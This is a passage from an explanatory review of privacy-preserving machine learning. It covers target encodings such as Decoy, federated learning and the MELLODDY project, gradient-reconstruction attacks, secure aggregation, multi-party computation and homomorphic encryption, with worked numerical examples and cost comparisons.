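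*PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025) describes how the owner can set the noise by simulation. The owner draws many sample datasets, runs the computation on each, and records how the outputs vary. It then adds enough bell-shaped noise to bring the mutual information below the limit, with more noise in the directions where the outputs vary more. A computation whose output hardly changes from one sample to the next needs little noise. Nobody has to analyse the computation itself, which can be infeasible for a neural network. More simulations allow less noise or more confidence in the result.

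This is a great advantage over worst-case guarantees such as differential privacy, but the owner has to be able to draw from the distribution. A hospital cannot generate new patients, so Xiao and Devadas suggest taking random subsets of the records it has. The guarantee then protects which records went into the subset. The success rate is also an average over the random draw, so it would barely change if an encoding exposed one patient in a thousand completely and revealed nothing about the others.

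In their 2024 paper on "learnable encryption", Xiao and colleagues used this framework to calculate limits on what masked, mixed or shuffled data can reveal once the owner adds noise. They report much better accuracy than earlier methods of calculation allowed for the same protection against reconstruction and against attacks that determine whether a person's record was used. Hwang and colleagues grant that these bounds are more general than their own but object that nobody has tested them against realistic attacks. A valid proof holds without such a test, but a test would show how much of the noise is necessary.

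### Attacks that need only the range

The newest work on the problem, *DECOY* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026), hides only part of each record. In its setting, an owner wants an outside provider to train a model and is willing to share the inputs but not the values to be predicted, called targets. For example, a building operator might share weather data but keep its electricity consumption secret. The owner encodes the targets, the provider trains a model to predict the encoded targets, and the owner decodes the predictions.

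Segalini and colleagues first attacked older ways of encoding targets. Their adversary had no original targets and knew only the range of their values. Suppose the provider knows that consumption is between 20 and 100 kilowatts. It finds the direction in which the encoded days differ most and assumes that this direction separates days of high consumption from days of low consumption. If three days score −3, 0 and 5 along it, the provider rescales the scores to fit the range and estimates 20, 50 and 100 kilowatts. This order may be reversed, and the researchers resolved that doubt in the adversary's favour.

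A different attack works against added noise. If the noise averages to zero, a model trained to predict noisy consumption from the weather learns the true average consumption for each kind of weather, so the provider's own model removes much of the noise.

The table gives the error of the best attack as a fraction of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. A value of 1 means no attack did better than that guess. The values are averages over four collections of time series (brain signals from two experiments, heart sounds and road traffic).

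| Encoding of the targets | Best attack's error |
|---|---|
| SiloFuse (a private neural network) | 0.67 |
| Multiplication by a secret random matrix | 0.67 |
| Secret rotation, shift and noise | 0.61 |
| Added noise only | 0.05 |
| Decoy, two strongest variants | 1.00 |

The paper's headline figure, a 95% cut in reconstruction error, is for added noise. With the other encodings, the error fell by between a third and two fifths. Segalini and colleagues tuned the matrix, rotation and noise methods for accurate predictions, so the noise was probably lighter than a cautious data owner would choose.

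### How Decoy works

Decoy removes the clues that these attacks use. The owner subtracts whatever a simple model can predict from the inputs, then reshapes the remaining values so that each follows a bell curve and none is correlated with another. It applies one secret random rotation, the key, to all records. Finally, it scales each record's vector to the same length. The encoded records are then spread evenly over a sphere, so they vary equally in every direction. The owner can undo every step except the last, where it uses the average length in place of each record's original length.

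The proof uses the fact that an evenly covered sphere looks the same after any rotation. The provider cannot tell which rotation the owner used, and each possible rotation decodes the same published numbers into a different set of plausible targets. No single reconstruction can be close to all of them. Segalini and colleagues prove that for every attack, there is at least one plausible set on which the attack does no better than guessing the average target for every record.

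This holds if the reshaped data are exactly bell-shaped, which real data are not. For such data, the lengths of the lists before the last step would vary by 12.5% around their average, but in the four collections they varied by 19% to 45%. The plausible sets also need to match only the overall distribution of the targets, not the weather on each day, so a provider that already knows how consumption depends on temperature could rule many of them out.

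In the tests, the adversary gained no improvement on any collection against the version that reshapes the data with ordinary statistics or the one that uses an autoencoder (a network trained to compress data and restore it). Another variant let the adversary's error fall to 0.79 on the heart sounds. Predictions stayed useful, and a Decoy variant had the best balance of accuracy and privacy in seven of eight comparisons. Switching off the secret rotation made no difference to the attacks, so the tests did not really challenge the key. An attack that looks for the direction of greatest variation finds it however the data is rotated.

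Guessing the middle of the range can also be a very weak baseline. On the heart sounds, an adversary who had seen the targets of just two recordings could guess their average and be more than a thousand times more accurate, without using the encodings. Decoy's encodings added little to that guess. On one of the brain-signal collections, where the adversary had to learn more from the encodings, Decoy resisted reconstruction well when two recordings and their encodings had leaked. The adversary's error was about 0.85 times that of the midpoint guess, compared with 0.12 times for SiloFuse. With 128 leaked recordings, the ratio fell to about 0.02 for both SiloFuse and Decoy's autoencoder version. Decoy uses the same key for every record, so an adversary with enough matched pairs can learn to reverse it, as happened with NeuraCrypt.

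Decoy also has only one owner and one provider. Segalini and colleagues did not test several owners with separate keys training one model. Hospitals that want to train together on scans would have a more basic problem, because the scans are inputs, which Decoy sends to the provider unencoded.

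## What does federated learning protect when the data stay with their owners?

An owner that uses encodings hands over an encoding of every record. In federated learning, the owner keeps the records and sends out only model updates. Google introduced the method in 2016 to train models on data held on people's phones. Because nobody collects the records in one place, a single theft like the one at Change Healthcare cannot expose them all. The remaining risk is that someone works out records from the updates.

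### One round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, the standard procedure, a coordinating server sends every owner the same model. Each owner trains its copy on its own records, often for several passes, and returns the new parameter values or just the changes. The server averages them, giving more weight to owners with more records, and sends out the result as the starting model for the next round. The rounds continue until the model is good enough or stops improving.

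Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records, and consider one parameter that starts at 2. After local training its value is 1 at the smallest hospital, 2 at the middle one and 3 at the largest. The new value is:

(100 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 600 × 3) / 1,000 = 2.5

The updates give the same answer. They are −1, 0 and +1, their weighted average is +0.5, and adding that to 2 gives 2.5. With an unweighted average, the result would be 2, and each patient at the smallest hospital would count six times as much as one at the largest. Weighting treats all patients equally, but it gives the largest hospital 60% of the influence on the model.

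Owners have to decide how long to train between rounds. If each takes a single step using all its records, the weighted average is exactly the step that one computer would have taken on the pooled data. This method, federated stochastic gradient descent (federated SGD), needs a round of communication for every step. Federated averaging needs far fewer rounds because owners take several steps between them, but their copies of the model diverge as they train. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic, for example, would each fit their copy to their own patients, and the average may suit neither group very well. Ellrott and colleagues list unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the risks of federated learning in biomedicine.

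### Who runs the server?

Owners who cannot agree on a trusted third party still have to agree on someone to run the server. They don't have to trust this operator as much as they would a custodian, because the operator never holds the records. But in the basic version of federated learning, the operator sees each owner's update separately and decides who takes part and which model each owner receives.

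Owners can instead exchange models directly with each other. The best-known scheme of this kind is swarm learning, which Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced in 2021 for medical data. The owners share a blockchain, a ledger that each of them keeps a copy of, and its rules determine who may join. In each round the network elects one owner to merge the parameters and send out the result, so no outsider is involved and no owner does the merging permanently.

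This divides the trust among the members but does not remove the need for it, because the elected owner receives the others' parameters, and over many rounds every member may be elected. Hospitals that already work together may not mind, but competing banks might well prefer to send their parameters to an outside company rather than to a rival.

### What ten drug companies gained

In the MELLODDY project, the best-documented case of competitors training together, ten pharmaceutical companies sought better predictions of how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, such as whether a molecule blocks a certain protein or is toxic to cells. Their test results were trade secrets, mostly without patent protection. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. The main training data were about 100 million measurements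 on some 20 million compounds, supplemented by about 2 billion cruder measurements.

The companies ran different tests, so one complete model would not have suited them all. They shared only the first part of the network, the trunk, which turns a description of a molecule into a list of numbers. Each company kept a private last part, the head, which turned those numbers into predictions for its own tests. Only the trunk's updates left each company, and the server combined them after every training step. The companies also removed the test names before training, so the platform identified each test only by a column number.

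Each drug company kept its data in its own cloud account, and the French company Owkin ran the central server. An outside security firm audited the whole system, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code. Computing for the third and last year cost about $1.2 million. One training run took roughly 20 passes through the data, and each pass took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours.

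*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies got better models than they had trained alone. The gains were small. Oldenhof and colleagues found that the joint model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% when predicting the strength of an effect. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, puts the companies' own models at 0.6 to 0.8 on the first task and 0.3 to 0.4 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.70 would therefore have risen to about 0.712, and one of 0.35 to about 0.363.

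The range of molecules for which the joint models could make confident predictions also grew, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review. Improvements were larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by smaller amounts. These companies already had very large datasets, so owners with few records may have more to gain.

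The collagen VI project, which also used federated learning, fits this pattern. The joint model had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.57 to 0.75 for models trained at one site, though on a very small test set. In a much larger study from 2022, Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on the scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Compared with a model trained on public scans, its outlines were 33% better for the part that surgeons would target and 23% better for the whole tumour. That comparison does not show how well each hospital could have done with only its own scans.

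Five drug companies have since started a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and similar medicines, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports. Eli Lilly now lets other companies use some of its models in return for training on their data. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, from Canada's Digital Health Discovery Platform, describes a system for hospitals that is still in development.

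### Why an update reveals data

Suppose a model predicts a risk score by multiplying a patient's age and blood pressure by one parameter each and adding a third parameter, a constant. A hospital trains it on one patient, who is 70 and has a blood pressure of 140, and the prediction is too high by 0.5. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the error times the number that the parameter multiplies, which is 1 for the constant. Leaving out the step size and the minus sign, the changes are 0.5 × 70 = 35 for age, 0.5 × 140 = 70 for blood pressure, and 0.5 for the constant. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two numbers by the third to get the patient's age and blood pressure, without knowing the error.

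Mixing patients in a batch helps protect their records. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, whose score is too low by 0.2, the totals become 27, 46 and 0.3. The same division then gives an age of 90 and a blood pressure of 153, which match neither patient. But the first layer of a neural network contains many small calculations of this kind, each with its own parameters, and they react differently to each patient. If one of them responds to only one patient in the batch, its part of the update reveals that patient's record.

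A server can also change the model so that it can recover private text from the updates. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) examines an attack in which the server adds a small probe layer to the model. From the updates to that layer, the server calculates the list of numbers that represents each piece of text in a radiology report, then uses the list to look up the text.

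Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, trace research on such attacks back to one that Zhu, Liu and Han published in 2019. The attack starts with random noise in place of the private image, calculates the update that the noise would have produced, and adjusts the noise until that update matches the real one. By 2020 other researchers could work out the image's label directly and match the updates more closely.

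Text was harder to recover than images because an attack can adjust pixels gradually but has to choose between distinct words. From 2021 on, attacks on text increasingly identified the words in a batch and then searched for their order, sometimes with the help of a language model. DAGER, from 2024, recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost exactly. It needed one owner's update separate from the others', and it stopped working once the batch held about as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as there are numbers in the model's representation of each token.

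An adversary may be able to learn something sensitive without reconstructing the data. The MELLODDY team found that someone who saw a single company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. In the pharmaceutical industry, just knowing that a rival has tested a compound can reveal the rival's strategy.

Longer local training should make it harder to infer the training data from an update, since each update combines many steps on many records. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that allows federated averaging on its data but forbids federated SGD for this reason. The MELLODDY companies combined their updates after every step, so they needed another way to hide them.

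### Adding up updates that nobody can read

The server needs only the total of the owners' updates, and secure aggregation lets it calculate that total without seeing any individual update. Each pair of owners agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One owner adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

The three hospitals from the earlier example, here called A, B and C, each multiply their parameter value by their number of records, which gives 100, 600 and 1,800. All arithmetic is modulo 10,000, so only the last four digits are kept. A and B agree on the mask 4,000, A and C on 7,500, and B and C on 2,200.

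| Hospital | Private value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | + 4,000 + 7,500 | 1,600 |
| B | 600 | − 4,000 + 2,200 | 8,800 |
| C | 1,800 | − 7,500 − 2,200 | 2,100 |

The messages add up to 12,500, or 2,500 modulo 10,000. Dividing by the 1,000 records gives 2.5, the same average as before. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999, so it reveals nothing about the hospital's value. InstaHide takes its name from the same masking method, which is safe only if the owners never reuse a mask.

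If hospital C loses its connection after the others have sent their messages, its masks do not cancel and the total is useless. In the usual protocol, owners therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets, so that those who remain can remove the missing owner's masks. MELLODDY skipped this step because all ten companies had to stay connected anyway. It added another mask, known to all the companies but not to the server, so the server could not read even the total.

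Masking every value in every step takes a lot of communication, so the companies used a shared secret to choose the same random subset of parameters in each step and sent values only for those.

### What a cheating server can do

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's value in a total, so it does not protect that value if the server's operator already knows the sum of the others. Suppose the operator invents hospitals A and B, with values of 100 and 600. It can subtract these from the total of 2,500 to get hospital C's value, 1,800. Ten companies that have signed a contract together can easily check who the others are, but a phone's owner cannot check whether the other phones in a round exist.

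The server can also send different models to different owners, as in an attack that Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described in 2022. The target gets the real model, and everyone else gets a version altered so that one part never reacts to any record. The other owners' updates for that part are all zero, so the total there is the target's update alone. Owners can prevent this by comparing the models they receive before they train. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on recovering text from updates, points out that attacks by a server that modifies the model are much stronger, but that owners who can audit the model or the protocol may detect them.

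A total can reveal an owner's data even if the server is honest. If nine companies take part in one step and ten in the next, a compound that leaves traces only in the second total probably belongs to the company that joined. To address this, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups.

They considered only curious adversaries, arguing that the companies had audited the code and that a company that tampered with the training would mostly damage its own model. This is reasonable for ten companies that all want the model, but less so for a consortium with a member who mainly wants the others' data.

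Secure aggregation also makes bad data harder to find, because it hides each owner's update from the server. A server that sees individual updates can look for outliers, or test whether the model improves when it includes a given owner's update. Hiding the updates also makes it hard to work out how much each owner contributed, which matters if the owners want to sell the model and divide the money.

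### What the average itself reveals

Every owner has to receive the new model, and any owner may be an attacker. An attack that Shrikanth and colleagues published in November 2026 recovers up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word. The attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the protocol and needs only the average that everyone receives, so secure aggregation does not prevent the attack. Until recently, the risk seemed small for text because that average mixes everyone's records.

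The adversary compares the model before and after the round to get the average update, then removes its own contribution. For example, if five participants' updates to a parameter average 5 and the adversary's own update is 1, the other four updates must add up to 24 and average 6.

The attacker next finds out which words the other participants used. A language model looks up each token in a table that has one row per token. In some models, training changes only the rows for tokens that occurred in the text, so the changed rows show which tokens it contained. In one test, this method identified 866 of the 921 tokens in the private text and no wrong ones.

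The attack then builds candidate sentences from the list, one token at a time. It favors continuations that read like normal language and fit the changes in the model's output table, where each token's row contains information about the words before it. For each finished sentence, the adversary calculates the update it would have caused, and accepts the sentence only if the real average contains that update in about the same proportion for at least three of the sentence's tokens.

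Finally, the attack subtracts the accepted sentences from the average, which makes the remaining ones easier to detect, and starts again. On 128 sentences from film reviews, the first pass found 51, and seven later passes that found more brought the total to 100, or 78.1%, with no false positives. That test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and four other participants with 32 sentences each, cut off at 16 tokens. In the same setting, the attack recovered 123 of 128 emails and 117 of 128 pieces of medical text. The emails came from the Enron collection, and the recovered lines included people's names and phone numbers.

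The headline 80.2% may come from the test on the larger GPT-J-6B, with 16 participants who have 64 sentences each. The paper's text does not link the figure to a particular test, but reports it for batches with up to four times as many tokens as the model uses numbers to represent each token. Of the listed settings, only this one reaches exactly four times.

These batches are much smaller than those used in most training. With 512 very short sentences, the recovery rate on Pythia-160M fell to between 41% and 43%, and it approached zero as batches grew further. The attack also recovered all 32 email excerpts when they were at most 48 tokens long but did much worse at 96 tokens, which is still shorter than most clinical letters. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all its tests,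 and only 38 of them were right.

In the main experiments, each participant contributes one gradient (the direction and size of a single training step) to the average, which is closer to federated SGD than to federated averaging with long local training. Shrikanth and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates (the size of each step) and report no change in recovery. This weakens the case for the hospital's rule in the *Blueprint* but does not refute it, because small steps barely move the parameters, so their sum looks much like one big step. A hospital that trains for several passes over thousands of long reports would send an update that mixes far more text than any in these tests. A few law firms adapting a language model to a few dozen short memos would be at much greater risk.

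Random noise reduced the attack's recovery to zero on the 128 film-review sentences at every level the researchers tried. Clipping, which limits the size of an update, made no difference. Recovery was also zero when the server used a different rule for applying the average, but Shrikanth and colleagues warn that a better attack could account for that rule.

### The European regulator's assessment

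The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Spanish data protection agency jointly assessed federated learning in June 2025. The assessment is not official policy, but data owners in Europe will probably take note of it. EDPS (2025) considers the method promising because owners share less personal data, keep better control over its use, and have no central store from which all the data could be stolen at once.

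The EDPS also warns against assuming that updates or the finished model are anonymous. Under the GDPR, information that someone can use to identify a person is personal data, and exchanging it requires a legal basis and safeguards. The EDPS therefore asks owners to find out at the start of a project, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what they exchange. It suggests safeguards including secure aggregation, protected hardware and noise, and adds that no single technique is enough.

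The EDPS thought that reconstructing the original data from updates would be difficult, would work for only a fraction of the records, and might be impossible in most cases. The 2026 results on text do not contradict this view for large rounds with long records, but they make it look too optimistic for small batches of short text, at least if participants add no noise.

It also points out that nobody can compare records across owners, so duplicates, inconsistent labels and deliberately false data are harder to find than in a pooled dataset.

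### Google sends the data after all

Google has used federated learning on phones for longer than anyone, but its newest system no longer keeps the data on them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones now encrypt their training data and upload it to protected hardware in Google's data centres. The hardware can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. In 2024 the group redefined federated learning as a setting in which participants control their data and the programs that may use it, wherever the computing happens.

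The old system used secure aggregation and had the weakness described above. With considerable effort, a phone's owner could inspect the software on the phone, but could not check what the server did. Now outsiders can read the published programs and see how much noise they add. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a middle course for farms, in which the farms keep their data and send model parameters, and only the server runs in protected hardware.

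The old system also left out most phones. While Google trained a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave 20.5 million any work, and another 6.5 million started but never finished, for example because they were unplugged. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

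With all the data at hand, Google can also space out each phone's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system could have used the same phone up to eight times and the new one at most three times. Each use reveals a little more about the phone's owner, so using each phone fewer times means less noise is needed to keep the same limit on what the model reveals. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as well with the new English model as with the one then in use, though the new model's limit was about three times as strict. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

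The models had at most 10 million parameters, a sixteenth of the size of the smallest language model in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. The "provable" guarantee limits what a model reveals about any one phone, and it holds only if the protected hardware works as intended. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of this hardware have known weaknesses. Two hospitals whose rules keep scans in the building could not use this system unless the rules changed, because they would have to upload the scans, though in encrypted form.

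## Can a model be trained on data that nobody else can read?

Google's new system still decrypts people's data, although only inside a protected chip. Cryptography can keep the data hidden even during the calculation. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold random-looking pieces of every record and train the model together on the pieces. With homomorphic encryption, a single computer trains on encrypted records without the key. Both methods have security proofs, which InstaHide and NeuraCrypt never had. Both can train small models, and multi-party computation has reached medium-sized language models, but they are hundreds to tens of thousands of times slower than ordinary training.

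### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients with a certain mutation they have in total. They have 5, 12 and 8, and none wants to reveal its own number. Each hospital splits its number into three shares that look random but add up to the number, and sends one share to each of three servers. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Hospital A, which has 5 patients, picks 62 and 48 at random, so its third share must be 95, because 62 + 48 + 95 = 205, which ends in 05.

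| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 62 | 48 | 95 | 5 |
| Hospital B | 33 | 15 | 64 | 12 |
| Hospital C | 71 | 74 | 63 | 8 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 66 | 37 | 22 | 25 |

Each server adds up its three shares and publishes only the sum. The published sums add up to 125, or 25 modulo 100, which is the right total. Recovering hospital A's count would take all three servers working together. If only servers 1 and 2 combine their shares, they know two of A's shares, but the missing one could be any number from 0 to 99, and so could A's count.

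The masks in secure aggregation hide values in the same way, but they only allow addition. Servers that hold shares can also do multiplication, so they can do all the training without anyone seeing the records, the updates or the unfinished model.

### Why multiplication needs messages

Training constantly multiplies records by parameters. Suppose two servers hold shares of x and y, so that x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂. The product is:

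xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Server 1 can calculate x₁y₁ and server 2 can calculate x₂y₂. The other two products, x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, each need one number from each server, and neither server may show its shares to the other.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before training starts, a dealer picks two random numbers a and b, calculates their product, and gives each server a share of a, b and ab. Take x = 6, y = 7, a = 31 and b = 58, so that ab is 1,798, or 98 modulo 100. The servers exchange just enough to learn d = x − a, which is 75 modulo 100, and e = y − b, which is 49. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is:

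xy = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e

The servers already have shares of ab, b and a, and both know d and e, so each can compute its share of the answer alone. Modulo 100, the four terms are 98, 50, 19 and 75, which add up to 242, which reduces to 42.

The servers need a new triple and a new exchange of messages each time they multiply two hidden numbers. The dealer must also keep the triples secret, because anyone who knows that a is 31 can add it to 75, modulo 100, and get the hidden number, 6.

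Fractions make the arithmetic less reliable. *VeilTune*, by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), stores each value as a whole number by multiplying it by 65,536, and the servers have to remove the extra factor after each multiplication. The fast way of doing this fails about once in two billion times for a product of 1, and more often for larger products, leaving the result off by about four billion. Such an error spoils only one prediction in a finished model, but during training it stays in the running averages that set the size of each update and distorts every later step. *VeilTune* therefore has the servers skip any step with an implausibly large update, without either server learning which steps they skipped.

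### The steps that cost the most

A neural network also needs non-linear steps such as ReLU. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the servers have to determine whether a hidden number is negative, which neither can do from its own share. They convert their shares of the number into shares of its binary digits and then compare the digits, which takes several rounds of messages. Softmax, which language models use in every layer to turn scores into weights, is harder to compute this way because it needs exponentials, divisions and usually a maximum. The work also grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

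In a training step that Xie and colleagues measured, matrix multiplications caused 9% of the traffic, and softmax and two other non-linear functions caused nearly all the rest. The multiplications needed little communication because most of the model's parameters were public, and a server can multiply its share by a public number without sending any messages. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that softmax took 75% of the time when training RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model. Working backwards through the network and updating the parameters took 73%. These figures overlap because working backwards includes softmax.

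### Who has to behave

With shares like those in the table, the owners' data stays private as long as at least one server keeps its shares from the others. Some faster protocols for three servers tolerate only one dishonest server. Instead of one organisation that everyone trusts, the owners need several that will not conspire, perhaps a hospital, a university and a government agency.

The data owners do not have to run the servers. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three dedicated servers train the model, and the institutions that own the data can go offline after sending in their shares. Owners therefore submit their data only once, which is also what made encodings attractive.

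The protocol runs more slowly when the servers are farther apart. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) point out that it is hard to guarantee that servers will not collude if they are in the same place and one provider controls them. Most published training times nevertheless come from fast local networks.

Most of these systems also assume that the servers may try to learn the private data but will follow the protocol. The usual argument is that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. In nearly all protocols of this type, a cheating server can add an error of its choice to a product without seeing the numbers. It can also reverse the result of a comparison. The researchers combined such errors to shift, enlarge or cancel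 the changes that records make to the model. Their attacks could make the model leak private data, including exact training records, with essentially no risk of detection. They simulated the attacks on unencrypted data rather than running them on a full protocol, but such protocols are known to allow the errors they used. Protocols that catch cheating exist, but they need more computing and more messages.

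### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs no second server. In a simplified scheme for single digits, the key is a secret number, such as 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the data owner adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of the key. A 2 might become 2 + 20 + 41 × 1,009 = 41,391, and a 4 might become 4 + 30 + 58 × 1,009 = 58,556. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,009 and keeps the last digit of the remainder.

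A server without the key can add the two encrypted numbers and get 99,947. The owner divides this by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 56. The last digit is 6, which is 2 + 4. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 22 × 34 = 748, and the last digit is 8, which is 2 × 4.

The noise has grown from 20 and 30 to 740. Suppose the server now multiplies the result by an encrypted 1 that has noise of 30. The answer should still be 8, but 748 × 31 is 23,188, which is larger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves a remainder of 990 and the owner reads 0. Multiplying makes the noise grow much faster than adding does, and once the noise is too large, the owner can no longer recover the data.

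Real schemes use far larger numbers but have the same limit. Most machine-learning work uses CKKS, which calculates with approximate decimal numbers and can pack 32,768 of them into one encrypted block. The server can add blocks, multiply them, and rotate the numbers inside them. It has to replace everything else, including ReLU and softmax, with formulas made of additions and multiplications. Each block starts with a fixed number of levels, each multiplication uses one up, and decryption fails if the server runs out.

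### Refreshing the data

Before that happens, the server has to refresh the block, which cryptographers call bootstrapping. The server carries out the decryption formula as an encrypted calculation, using an encrypted copy of the key. The result is a new encryption of the same numbers with more levels left, and the server never sees the numbers. The refresh itself uses up levels, 15 in the design that *Pacifo* (2026) describes.

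Mihara (2026) reports in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* that one refresh took 473 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics processor. Training needs many refreshes. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small two-layer language model on encrypted text. Each training step on 16 short texts took 650 seconds on one Nvidia H200 data-centre processor. The step's 919 refreshes, some of which also calculated a non-linear function, took 407 of those seconds.

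The key holder could instead decrypt the blocks and encrypt them again, which is much quicker, but it would have to stay online throughout training.

Several owners also have to agree on who holds the key. Mihara assumes one trusted key owner, who encrypts the data and decrypts the finished model. That suits one hospital that rents a computer, but if three hospitals encrypt their records with the same key, its holder could read all the records. The hospitals can split the key so that decryption needs all of them, but then they all have to be available at the end to decrypt the model.

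Homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the right program, and it doesn't limit what the decrypted model reveals about the training data.

### What training costs now

The figures below are for training only.

| Model | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that finds disease-related cells | Multi-party computation, three servers | 20 passes through the data in about 20 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, or 45 minutes at 1 gigabit |
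| RoBERTa-large, all parameters (*SecP-Tuning*) | Multi-party computation, two parties | About 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic per step |
| Digit recogniser with 6,784 weights (Mihara) | Homomorphic encryption | 49 minutes for ten passes over 4,800 images |
| Two-layer language model, adapter only (Zhang and colleagues) | Homomorphic encryption | 650 seconds per step of 16 texts |

Encryption hardly reduces accuracy. Mihara's encrypted model recognised 90.35% of the test digits, compared with 90.41% for an identical model trained without encryption. The cell project also trained a model to estimate the proportion of leukaemia cells in a sample. On a test set of only 42 samples, it was off by an average of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an unprotected version. The language model lost a little more. Its scores on three tasks averaged 0.736 or 0.746 with encryption and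 0.755 or 0.750 without, depending on the formula that replaced softmax.

Training the digit recogniser for ten passes takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in roughly a second, so encryption made training about 3,000 times slower. A similar run took nearly 41 hours on 12 threads of a desktop processor without the graphics card.

For the two-layer language model, the slowdown is probably more than 10,000 times. Huang, Maeng and Suh report that running a similar 12-layer model on one text takes 22 billion operations. Two layers would take about 3.7 billion, and training on a text takes roughly three times as many operations as running the model on it. A training step on sixteen texts therefore needs less than 200 billion operations, which an H200 should finish in well under a twentieth of a second. At 650 seconds a step, five passes through the 3,668 sentence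 pairs in MRPC, one of the test collections, would take more than eight days.

Zhang and colleagues' method is eight times faster than the best earlier one, which they rebuilt on the same hardware for the comparison. *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which proposes a rival method, used the earlier method's results to estimate that Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, would take about 4,455 seconds per text. The estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An eighth of 4,455 seconds would still be about nine minutes for each text in each pass.

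Traffic is the main expense of multi-party computation. At the cloud price of two cents per gigabyte that Huang, Maeng and Suh use, sending the 970 gigabytes for each training step of RoBERTa-large would cost about $19. The published numbers for that step are not quite consistent. *SecP-Tuning* gives the network speed as 3 gigabits per second, at which 970 gigabytes would take about 43 minutes to send, not the published 10. The numbers would be consistent if the speed were 3 gigabytes per second.

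Newer methods avoid much of this work. SecP-Tuning trains only a short prompt placed before the text, which it finds by trial and error instead of working backwards through the network. Its paper reports a 12-fold speedup over training all the parameters. Xie and colleagues object that this trial and error needs about 16 times as many steps to converge. VeilTune does work backwards but trains only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a public model. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, it was 26 times faster than training all of RoBERTa-large and needed a seventeenth of the traffic. Its accuracy on four tasks was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of ordinary training.

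People still cite an older estimate that encrypted calculation is 100 to 10,000 times slower than ordinary calculation. Yala and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue for Syfer, citing a 2021 paper. The estimate was for running a finished model, not training one, and the hardware and methods have changed since then.

### Running a finished model

Running a model takes less work than training it because there are no backward steps or updates, and errors don't build up. Huang, Maeng and Suh compared methods on BERT-Base (a 12-layer language model) and ResNet-50 (an image classifier). In one kind of multi-party computation, the servers convert shares into binary digits, as described above. In the other, function secret sharing, a dealer prepares large single-use keys that replace most of the messages. The times below are in seconds for one input and include the preparation.

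| Method | BERT-Base, local | BERT-Base, long distance | ResNet-50, local | ResNet-50, long distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party, binary digits | 9.1 | 187 | 2.5 | 37 |
| Multi-party, single-use keys | 24 | 55 | 15 | 29 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 149 | 149 | 164 | 164 |

Both networks carry a gigabyte per second, but a round trip takes 70 milliseconds over the long distance and 0.02 milliseconds locally. Processing 128 texts at once greatly reduces the time per text because they share the waiting time. With such a batch, the binary-digit method needed about 7 seconds per text for BERT-Base over the long distance. The figures for homomorphic encryption are partly estimates because the largest steps did not fit into the graphics processor's memory.

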